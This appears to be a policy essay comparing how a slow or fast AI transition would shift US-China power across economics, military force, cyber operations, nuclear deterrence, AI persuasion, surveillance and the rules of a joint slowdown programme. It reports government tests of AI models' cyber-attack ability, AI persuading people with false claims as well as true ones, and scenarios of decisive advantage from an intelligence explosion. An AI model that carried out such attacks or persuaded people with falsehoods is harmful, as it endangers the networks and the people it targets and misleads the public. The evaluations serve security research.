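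Klaassen and McDonald use Ding's argument to warn that China may already be years ahead in using AI. They cite 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, DeepSeek models in 260 hospitals, and a survey in which 72% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. These examples show that China can introduce technology quickly where the state wants it, but not that the average Chinese company uses AI more, or better, than the average American one. They report that only 40% of American and European companies had adopted AI, but give no Chinese figure for comparison.

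Ding himself, however, finds China much stronger at producing new technology than at spreading it. He thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI because more of its universities can train people to apply it. His historical cases support the claim that spreading a technology takes decades and depends on skills, but they are weaker evidence about AI that could install itself, retrain users and manage a factory. If AI could do those things, the shortage of skills that slowed earlier technologies would matter less, and money, energy and machines would matter more.

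Pace matters here because deployment takes time. In a very fast transition, the country with the best AI might win before most businesses had reorganised around it. In a slow one, wide use of slightly older models could be worth more than a seven-month lead. Whether that would help democracies depends on whether Ding is right about China or Klaassen and McDonald are. So far there is little evidence of a large Chinese lead in deployment.

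### When slowness helps democracies and when it hurts

If the United States and its allies would win a fast race and stop others from copying them, going slowly means giving up the chance to outgrow everyone else. This loss is limited, because replacing likely democratic dominance with rough equality need not make authoritarian dominance more likely. If China would have a real chance of winning a fast race, for example because robots and power plants turn out to matter more than chips, going slowly can make Chinese dominance less likely by giving other countries time to copy and respond.

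The timing of the slow years matters a great deal. If they come before AI can replace most workers, economies grow at ordinary rates, and China gains roughly 10% to 34% on the United States in ten years. Ageing slightly reduces that gain, and democracies have time to build their own factories and power plants.

If the slow years come after AI can replace most workers, small differences in how fast each side builds compound into a very large gap in industrial capacity. Suppose both sides have equally good AI, but China's factories and robots double every ten months and America's every twelve. After ten years China has doubled twelve times and America ten, so China's industry has quadrupled relative to America's. America and its allies would gain the same advantage if they were the ones building faster, for example because they had more chips to run the robots.

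Much of Plan A would take place in this later period. It would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s. It projects double-digit or even triple-digit annual economic growth during that time, so it also confines AI-driven growth to jointly monitored zones. Without such a limit, the side with more factories could outgrow the other even if an agreement kept their AI equal. Democracies that want a long transition therefore have an economic reason to take most of the delay early and to start building industrial capacity well before AI can run it.

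## Military strength: from AI capability to usable force

A state with a strong economy can buy more weapons, and one with better AI may be able to design better ones. Neither advantage helps much in a war until soldiers have the weapons and know how to use them. Getting to that point usually takes far longer than seven months, the measured American lead in AI.

### From a model to a force

| Step | What it involves | Rough time |
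|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model | Connecting it to secret networks and military data | Months |
| Testing | Finding out when it fails, including when an enemy interferes | Months for software, years for a new weapon |
| Procurement | Getting a budget and signing contracts | One to two years in peacetime |
| Mass production | Securing parts and building factories | Months for small drones, years for ships |
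| Training | Teaching crews and commanders to use it | Months to a few years |
| Doctrine | Working out how to fight with it and reorganising units | Years, sometimes decades |

These times are approximate, and the steps can overlap. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version.

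Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, said in an interview for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The history of the tank supports him. In 1940 France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But Germany had put radios in its tanks, grouped them into divisions and practised using them with aircraft, and it defeated France in six weeks.

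War can greatly speed up weapons production. Ukraine made thousands of drones in 2022 and about two million in 2024. Peacetime efforts to move fast have worked less well. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly delivered only hundreds.

Suppose one country has a model L months before its rival, and each country needs M months to turn a model into a force. Then

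lead in forces = L + M(rival) − M(leader)

If both countries need four years to turn AI capability into usable force, a seven-month lead in models becomes a seven-month lead in forces four years later. If the rival needs only three years, it fields the new force five months before the leader does.

If superintelligence arrives within two years, both sides will still have mostly the forces they have today. A lead in AI could then end before it changed anything except software, unless very advanced AI speeds up weapons development and production by testing designs in simulation and running the factories. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the possibility of such rapid change seriously, but they also report the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

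In a ten-year transition, both countries could go through the whole process at least twice. How quickly each absorbs new models would then matter more than who had them first, and it is unclear which country would absorb them faster. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, considers China's stable relationship between the state and its technology companies an advantage. The Communist Party directs those companies, and a national plan speeds their technology to the armed forces. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, while American forces have used Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran.

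The United States also has more chips for military AI. According to Segal, it had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. The United States could therefore match all of China's capacity by turning a fifth of its own over to military use. These shares don't measure how quickly it could do so in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the time between a government's decision to use the country's chips for national purposes and the chips being ready. This delay might be shorter for a government that already directs its companies.

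AI planning software could matter before any new weapon exists. Many military operations contain traps, where a move looks good until an opponent's reply several steps later. Pruet and colleagues point out that a side whose AI looks ten steps ahead will fall for a trap that takes twelve steps to see, while a slightly better system will avoid it. A small difference in AI could therefore have a sudden effect on a campaign. This is still theory, and real wars involve far more hidden information than the games in which AI has shown this skill.

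### Cyber operations

A lead in AI turns into military advantage faster in cyber operations than in any other kind of warfare. An AI agent that can break into a network doesn't have to be manufactured, and thousands of copies can run as soon as there are chips for them.

The most useful public estimate of this lead is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave Chinese open-weight models the same tests as closed American ones, then compared the release dates of models that did about equally well. The lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from this comparison.

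The shorter figure comes from 70 small tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, did about as well as American models from February. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model from the previous November. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and they include no defenders who fight back. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether Chinese developers can match the much larger jump that two American models made in April.

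Tests of the next Chinese model suggested that they had not yet done so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American government tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the leading American models gained full control in 20 and Kimi K3 in none. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

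Results for GLM-5.3, which followed in August, are mixed. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a US government institute put it about four months behind. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. But the security firm Irregular found that it completed only three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the typical lag, but the gap seems wider on the hardest attacks, which probably matter most against well-defended military targets.

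The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is worse at hacking than at other work because Chinese companies can't easily distil this skill. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trains on Claude's answers gets few examples of advanced hacking. If The Decoder is right, China has to develop most of its cyber capability itself, and this progress would hardly slow if American companies stopped. China could then close a seven-month lag in about seven months, instead of the 13 that the earlier model gave for AI in general.

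The tests also don't measure much of what a state can do. China's military may have models that outsiders haven't tested, and it has skilled human hackers. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state group had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. An attacker already inside a power company's network can do great damage with ordinary tools.

Time also helps defenders. AISI sees the lag as a chance for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before anyone can download similar capabilities without safeguards. Over ten years, defenders could use AI to find and fix most of the flaws that AI of that level can exploit. This would take money and probably legislation, because hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that they can't easily update. The number of factories hardly matters in cyber operations. A fast transition favours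 the side with better AI, while a slower one weakens that advantage and favours the side that repairs its networks more thoroughly.

### Drones and ships

China can make far more drones than the United States. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Reuters that Russia and Ukraine were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and hoped to buy at least a million within two or three years. Army purchases don't measure how many drones American factories could make, but those factories could not quickly close a gap this large. Many drone makers in democratic countries also depend on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets, which Beijing could stop selling.

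Better AI makes each drone more useful. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that recognises its target can still finish the attack on its own. Recognising a target takes only a small model on a cheap chip, so a lead in the largest models gives only a limited advantage.

The engineer Frederick Lanchester described in 1916 how quality trades off against numbers. If every unit on each side can fire at every unit on the other, then

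strength = quality × number²

where quality is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. If China had eight million drones and the United States one million, American drones would have to be 64 times as good to make up for it. If units can't concentrate their fire in this way, strength is closer to quality × number, and eight times as good would be enough. The second rule probably fits drones better, because most of them attack soldiers and vehicles instead of each other. Even so, a few months of AI progress are unlikely to make a drone eight times as effective.

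The gap in shipbuilding is even larger. A US naval intelligence estimate that became public in 2023 put Chinese shipyard capacity at about 23 million tons and American capacity at under 100,000, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. Most of this capacity is for merchant ships, and warships also need radars, missiles and trained crews. But China builds warships quickly too. The Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in China's navy in 2024 and expected 435 by 2030. The US Navy has just under 300, although they are larger on average.

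China's lead in shipbuilding is much smaller if American allies are counted. In 2023 China delivered about 51% of the world's new merchant tonnage, South Korea 28% and Japan 15%. Those two democracies together built almost as much as China, but American law bars the navy from using foreign yards unless the president grants an exception.

Domestic programmes have also been slow. In 2020 the US Navy ordered the first of a new class of frigates, based on an existing European design to get the first ship by 2026. The navy then changed much of the design, and delivery slipped to 2029. In November 2025 it cancelled all but two of the ships.

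A warship ordered now would arrive too late to affect a two-year race. In a ten-year transition, shipyards and drone factories would largely determine what each side had to fight with. More time therefore favours the side with more factories, which at present is China. A joint programme that limited AI but not weapons production would hold back the United States where it leads militarily and let China build on its advantage in manufacturing. The best way for democracies to prevent this is to use Korean and Japanese yards and make their own drone parts, and a slow transition gives them time to do both.

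Having more weapons matters less when the attacker has to cross the sea. To invade Taiwan, China would have to send ships across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Taiwan could attack them with cheap drones in the air and on the water, and could inflict heavy losses with far fewer drones than China has. Mass production might therefore make conquest harder, even if China produced the most.

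### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A country that has lost its cities can still destroy the attacker's if some of its weapons survive. To make this likely, nuclear states hide missiles on submarines or move them on trucks. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI could find and destroy these weapons, or build a missile defence that no surviving weapon could penetrate. Either capability would bring whoever had it much closer to a decisive strategic advantage.

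Pruet and colleagues give undersea sensing as an example. If AI sped up progress tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. AI might do this by helping to discover better superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea. AI has shown some promise in that search, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even after a discovery, a state would still have to build the sensors and spread them across huge areas of ocean.

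The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability between nuclear-armed states (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). An attacker would have to carry out an extremely complex operation that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep control systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

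A simple calculation shows how hard the attacker's task is. Suppose the defender has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none do is about 5%. If a missile defence also stops 90% of whatever survives, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, a single breakthrough could expose all of them or a single mistake could save dozens, so the attacker would be even less sure of its chances.

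Missile defence has a poor record even against much easier targets. By the end of 2023, the American system against long-range missiles had hit its target in 12 of 21 tests, all of them planned in advance. AI could improve that record, but it could also help attackers design better decoys.

Fearon's argument is strong when rivals have time to respond. It is weaker if an intelligence explosion produces sensors and interceptors faster than rivals can adapt. That would require the leader to have both much better AI and factories that can build the equipment quickly. A rival that believed this was about to happen, even wrongly, could attack out of fear, a danger that Rendall and colleagues take seriously.

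More time mostly helps whichever state is trying to protect its weapons. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Factories also help, since they can produce launchers and decoys as well as weapons. Extra launchers restore a country's ability to retaliate, but they would not let it disarm anyone else. A long transition therefore makes a disarming strike by either side less likely, whether its strength is in AI or factories.

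The United States might also lose from a breakthrough in sensing that both it and China acquired. It keeps more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines, while China relies more on land-based missiles. If AI could find submarines but not truck-mounted missiles, discovering how first would help the United States only a little once China could do it too.

### Democracies and autocracies at war

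Armies with equal weapons may not be equally effective. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won about three-quarters of their wars since 1815 and over 90% of the wars they started. They argued that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative.

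Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009. When he included wars that ended in a draw, and separated countries that joined a war later from those attacked at the start, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Great-power wars are also rare, so even a real average advantage would be a weak guide to a war between the United States and China, and it would be unwise to count on democracy to make up for a shortage of ships.

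How a ruler treats his officers may matter more to military strength than the type of regime. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge shows that rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict training and keep units from communicating with one another. These measures protect the ruler but make the army worse at fighting. Saddam Hussein relaxed them for some of his best units late in the war with Iran, and Iraqi forces improved markedly. North Vietnam was a one-party state, but its leaders had little fear of a coup and its army was consistently effective.

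This problem may affect China. In 2022 six generals sat with Xi Jinping on the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. By early 2026 he had removed or begun investigating five of them. He may have been fighting corruption as well as disloyalty, but the armed forces still lost experienced commanders, and those who remain have reason to avoid taking initiative.

Automated forces could free a ruler from having to choose between a loyal army and a skilled one. If he trusted his machines, he could let units work together and give them the best available training and tactics without worrying that they would turn on him. This would help an insecure dictator more than an elected government whose officers already accept civilian control. But he would have to trust the engineers who wrote the software, and he could lose the whole army at once if an enemy found a flaw that all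 the machines shared. The advantage therefore depends on AI that is secure as well as capable. The longer such systems take to arrive, the longer democracies keep whatever military benefit they get from having more trustworthy officers.

Democracies may also limit automated forces in ways their rivals don't. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Companies can object too. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was unwilling to let a supplier decide how it may fight and designated the company a supply chain risk, which Segal sees as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate others.

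These limits are only a small military disadvantage today, since AI still makes mistakes that a human operator can catch. The disadvantage would grow if machines could make better decisions than people in a fraction of the time, because a force that waited for human approval would often shoot second. Both countries could accept the same limit, as Trump and Xi have said they will. But compliance would be difficult to verify, since a drone that waits for permission can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other.

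## Information: persuasion, censorship and surveillance

States also compete over what people know and believe. AI can help a government persuade people in other countries, watch and silence its own citizens, and find out what those citizens think. Authoritarian states could gain from all of these uses. Existing AI is good enough for most of them, so they would continue during a slowdown, however strictly governments limited the development of more advanced AI.

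### Persuading people abroad

Foreigners can reach voters in a democracy fairly easily. Americans can read Chinese and Russian state media, argue with anonymous accounts and download Chinese AI models. China blocks most foreign social networks, news sites and chatbots. If AI makes persuasion much more effective, this difference favours China.

Four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants, first published in June, provide good evidence of how persuasive AI has become (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system arguing for it, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something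 non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control chat did.

| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance, and were still four points behind the AI.

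AI seems to be more persuasive than human debaters mainly because it writes more. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People's views shifted more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

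In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

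These experiments did not involve votes or foreign campaigns. A foreign government can't pay its targets to sit through a 14-minute conversation, and people who agree to one may be easier to persuade than those who don't. If a campaign had such a conversation with 1% of a country's voters just before an election, average opinion would move by about 0.13 points out of 100, or by 0.02 points if the conversations took place ten months earlier. That might decide a very close election if the campaign reached the right voters. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the American presidential election of 2016.

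Russia tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election. In 2023 the political scientist Gregory Eady and his colleagues studied Americans who had seen posts from Russian influence accounts on Twitter. They found no measurable effect on attitudes or votes, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. But those accounts could not hold long, individual conversations with millions of people at once, so the result is only mildly reassuring about AI.

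A suspected influence campaign can do harm even if nobody knows how many votes it changed. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign, which officials linked to Russia, for a little-known nationalist. The court may have been right, but its decision voided the votes people had already cast.

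Chatbots that people consult every day could have more influence than campaigns that must first find an audience, because repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading. Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested this, but they point out that developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Chinese open-weight models already have political restrictions and are popular abroad. Users can remove some of these restrictions, as the American company Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model in 2025, but most people will use a model without modifying it.

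### Surveillance and unrest in China

The best evidence on control at home is about facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether AI strengthens the Chinese regime and whether the regime's purchases also strengthen AI companies. It matches 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

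Unrest led security agencies to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on one city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy more where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which local officials don't control. Certain weather makes unrest more likely in a place when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. Where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, this weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together cut the effect by about half. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks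 made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just due to some cities being better run.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. In two of the four main versions of the test, the one-quarter reduction meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. Chinese censorship may also hide some unrest, although Beraja and colleagues argue that censors mostly leave local incidents alone. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

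Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early example of AI reducing the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

The companies benefited too. Two years after its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. This may be partly because police contracts give companies access to government data, such as street video, for training their systems.

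The mutual benefit between the regime and its AI companies seems strong enough to help keep the Communist Party in power, but it probably does little to close the American lead in frontier AI. Street video is very useful for recognising faces but much less useful for training a model to write software or do research. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund rather than a police supplier.

### Exporting surveillance

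Other governments can buy the same technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and the United States to 57.

Autocracies and weak democracies in this group averaged 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while mature democracies averaged 1.6 and 2.4. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technologies in those years, which suggests that they wanted surveillance in particular.

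These purchases coincided with less fair elections and other signs of democratic decline. The technology may not have caused the decline, because a government planning a crackdown might buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI showed no such decline in their elections, so strong institutions may matter more than who made the cameras.

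### Censorship with language models

Governments can use facial recognition to identify people who attended a protest, and language models to analyse what people write before one. Older censorship software searched for forbidden words, which Chinese internet users evaded with puns and coded phrases. Language models can often detect the meaning anyway, and they are cheap to run. At 10 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a plausible price for a small model, analysing a billion messages a day of about 100 tokens each would cost about $10,000 a day.

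The Chinese Communist Party already uses language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance, according to *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI. A summary from the Human Rights Foundation adds that Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. Censorship inside the models may also be getting harder to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusing to answer, which users can see, towards reframing the subject in line with the state's position, which they may accept as accurate.

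China continues to add to these tools. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (Human Rights in China, 2026) describes new censorship and surveillance technologies, and raises the concern that a new international AI alliance could spread Chinese restrictions to models abroad. The state clearly uses language models for control, but no study like the weather test shows how much unrest they prevent.

### What rulers know

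Dictators have trouble finding out what is happening in their own countries. Citizens hide their opinions because criticism is dangerous, and officials hide failures because bad news can end their careers. Elections and a free press give democratic leaders this information whether they want it or not.

AI could let autocracies estimate public opinion without elections or open debate. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that Iranian government agencies have already estimated public attitudes using software that detects positive or negative feelings in text. If such methods worked well, autocracies would get one of the main benefits of democracy without giving up power.

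Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could reinforce rulers' errors. An AI system learns from data that censorship and fear have distorted. The ruler acts on its conclusions, and those actions distort the next round of data. Democracies have biased data too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose mistakes that nobody around a dictator dares to mention.

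More data may not help. Suppose 40% of citizens are unhappy with a policy and half of them say so online. A system that takes posts at face value reports that 20% are unhappy. The police use the same system to find and punish critics, so a year later only a quarter of the unhappy people speak openly, and the system reports 10%. The ruler concludes that the policy is becoming more popular, though nobody has changed their mind. Reading ten times as many posts would give the same wrong answer.

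Policing can produce the same kind of error. In Xinjiang, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity documents to people's physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that officials consider a sign of instability. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* notes that the authorities sometimes act on the platform's uncertain predictions. If they record each detention as a correctly identified threat, the system will learn from its false alarms as if they were correct.

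But rulers could also use AI to study things that are harder to fake than online posts, such as how much money people move abroad or how many workers quit. A capable model might detect that complaints fall after arrests and adjust for people's fear of complaining. Leaders could also use uncensored models privately while everyone else used censored ones. Farrell and colleagues were writing in 2022 about machine learning that finds patterns in data, and their argument is weaker for AI that can reason about why the data are wrong. Even then, the ruler would have to listen to the AI's findings, and local officials would still have reasons to falsify the figures they supply.

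AI could also let the state hide criticism without losing the information in it. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed much criticism of the government and mainly removed posts that might lead to collective action. One possible reason is that Beijing learns from public complaints which local officials are failing. With language models, the state could read every complaint without letting the public see any, though people might stop complaining if they never saw anyone else do it.

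In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the zero-Covid lockdowns, despite some of the most extensive surveillance in the world. Police then used phone data and cameras to trace protesters, and within weeks the government abandoned most of the policy. Surveillance clearly helped the government repress dissent, but it is less clear whether leaders knew how angry people were before the protests. If they did, they waited a long time to act on it.

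On present evidence, AI has helped authoritarian governments control people more than it has helped them understand people. Control can keep a government in power, but one that doesn't understand its people makes serious mistakes. A ruler with bad information is also more dangerous to other countries, because he may start a war he can't win.

### Does AI make closed systems more stable?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that it may, in an August 2025 column published in The Jakarta Post (2025) and Nepali Times. About twenty years ago, he described the link between openness and stability as a J-shaped curve, in which firmly closed countries are fairly stable, fully open ones are more stable still, and those in between are the least stable. At the time, the internet seemed to be helping citizens and open societies.

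Bremmer thinks that data and AI have reversed this, because they give power to whoever controls the largest datasets. He expects both very closed and very open societies to become more fragile at first. Later, as AI improves and control over the best models becomes more concentrated, closed systems could become the most stable. He expects the United States to benefit as well as China, and to become more centralised too, with a small group of technology companies gaining influence over public life, while Europe and Japan fall behind.

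The results on facial recognition support the part of his argument about autocracies, but there is less evidence for the part about democracies. Democracy was declining in many countries before chatbots existed, and the persuasion experiments don't show that chatbots have made any country less stable. A stable autocracy also isn't necessarily powerful. North Korea has been stable for decades without coming close to dominating another country.

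Bremmer's forecast also depends on who controls AI, and he thinks decentralised open-source models could prevent the worst outcomes. He cites engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building a model on top of DeepSeek to keep advanced AI in civic hands. A slowdown could give such projects time to catch up. But a slowdown that banned powerful open models and left the best systems to a few companies or governments could cause the concentration he fears. He also acknowledges that open models make misuse easier, so governments would have to weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of concentration.

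### What continues during a slowdown

Surveillance is the effect most likely to grow even if AI stops improving. The evidence on facial recognition comes from systems that are now more than five years old, and many governments have yet to install them widely. Over a ten-year transition, they could buy cameras and link databases without using any new frontier models. In China, where cameras are already common, the growth would come mainly from using language models to read what the state collects.

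Better surveillance may not change the number of democracies much. If it halved the rate at which autocracies become democratic, from 1% to 0.5% a year, democracies would make up about 43% of states after ten years instead of 45%, a difference of about four countries. Its effect on China matters more, because it makes democracy there, already unlikely within ten years, even less likely.

Foreign persuasion would continue too. Hackenburg and colleagues tested systems including ChatGPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and much of the AI advantage came from writing faster and at greater length, which doesn't require a better model. But the changes in opinion mostly fade within ten months, so they don't accumulate from year to year. The danger would grow mainly if people came to rely on chatbots for political information, or if campaigns found ways to talk to the same people repeatedly.

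AI could leave authoritarian rulers better or worse informed. If it stays near its present level, years of distorted data may make an authoritarian government's mistakes worse, so a slow transition might even help democracies in this respect. The authoritarian disadvantage could shrink, though, if AI gets better at correcting for fear and false reports.

Democracies could use the time to build defences, but some popular ones look weak. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Participants in their own study were so bad at spotting false claims that teaching people to be more sceptical may not help much either. Limiting the length and speed of chatbot replies would reduce AI's persuasive advantage, but a foreign government running its own model would ignore the rule.

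Controlling access looks more promising. Social networks and messaging services could require proof that an account belongs to a real person, which would make it harder for one campaign to run a million conversations. Such a system would need careful design, because one that recorded everyone's identity would also help a government watch its critics. Independent testers could check popular chatbots for false claims and political slant, including the Chinese models that companies build into their products.

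Democracies could also make censorship harder by releasing open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. People could ask one about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre without an internet connection, so a censor couldn't block it by cutting access to a website. They could also copy it as easily as a film, though owning one would still be risky.

In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. Officials said such work had led to censorship of Americans, a concern that new institutions would have to address. Rebuilding this capacity would take a few years at most, so a government that wanted to do it could finish during even a fairly short slowdown.

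## How the rules of a joint programme move the balance

A joint programme stops China from using a slowdown to overtake the United States unopposed, but the balance of power can still shift. After ten years, China could have a tenth of America's compute under one programme and more than half under another. The difference comes from the rules on how much compute each country may own, whether companies must publish their research, who shares in the growth, and what each side keeps if the agreement breaks down.

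### Compute and research under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the fullest example, and it would greatly change the distribution of compute. Davidson gives the figures in a footnote to his critique for Forethought.

| Share of world AI compute | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040, if the deal holds | 35% | 20% | 45% |

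The United States goes from having 10 times as much compute as China to having 1.75 times as much. Its share of world compute falls by an average of 4.5 percentage points in each year of the programme, while China's rises by 1.2 and other countries' by 3.3. No country ends up with less compute than it started with, because the world total grows about 10,000-fold. China would have about 25,000 times as much as at the start and the United States about 4,400 times.

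Other countries gain the most, so the balance between democratic and authoritarian power depends heavily on which ones they are. If two-thirds of their compute belonged to American allies, the United States and its allies would fall from 11 times China's compute to a little over three times. If Gulf monarchies hosted much of it instead, more of the gain would go to authoritarian states.

The plan also requires companies to publish how they design and train their models. They may keep secret their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their customers' conversations. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. The United States would in fact lose most of its compute lead, though it would still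 have more compute than China.

Under the earlier rule of thumb, each doubling of the compute ratio is worth about 3.25 months, so a ratio of 10 is worth almost 11 months and a ratio of 1.75 only about two and a half. Publication would shrink even that, because extra compute helps partly by allowing more experiments, and everyone could read the results.

Kokotajlo accepts that publication is a serious concession to China. He wants it anyway because outsiders could then spot dangerous work and see what values companies put into their models. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He replies that a company could do a lot between monthly visits, and that an auditor might mistake dangerous research for harmless safety work.

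Governments could also share research with each other and keep it from the public. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one commenter proposes that the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories and ban publishing. Another objects that if a laboratory discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret. Secrecy from the public would therefore do little to preserve the American lead over China, though it would keep the research from third countries and private groups.

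### Ceilings and growth

While the deal holds, a lead in models matters much less than it does today. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would raise a common ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo argues that if nobody may start an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead doesn't let anyone take over the world. The main difference would then be how many copies of similar AI systems each country could run. With 1.75 times China's compute, the United States could run 1.75 times as many.

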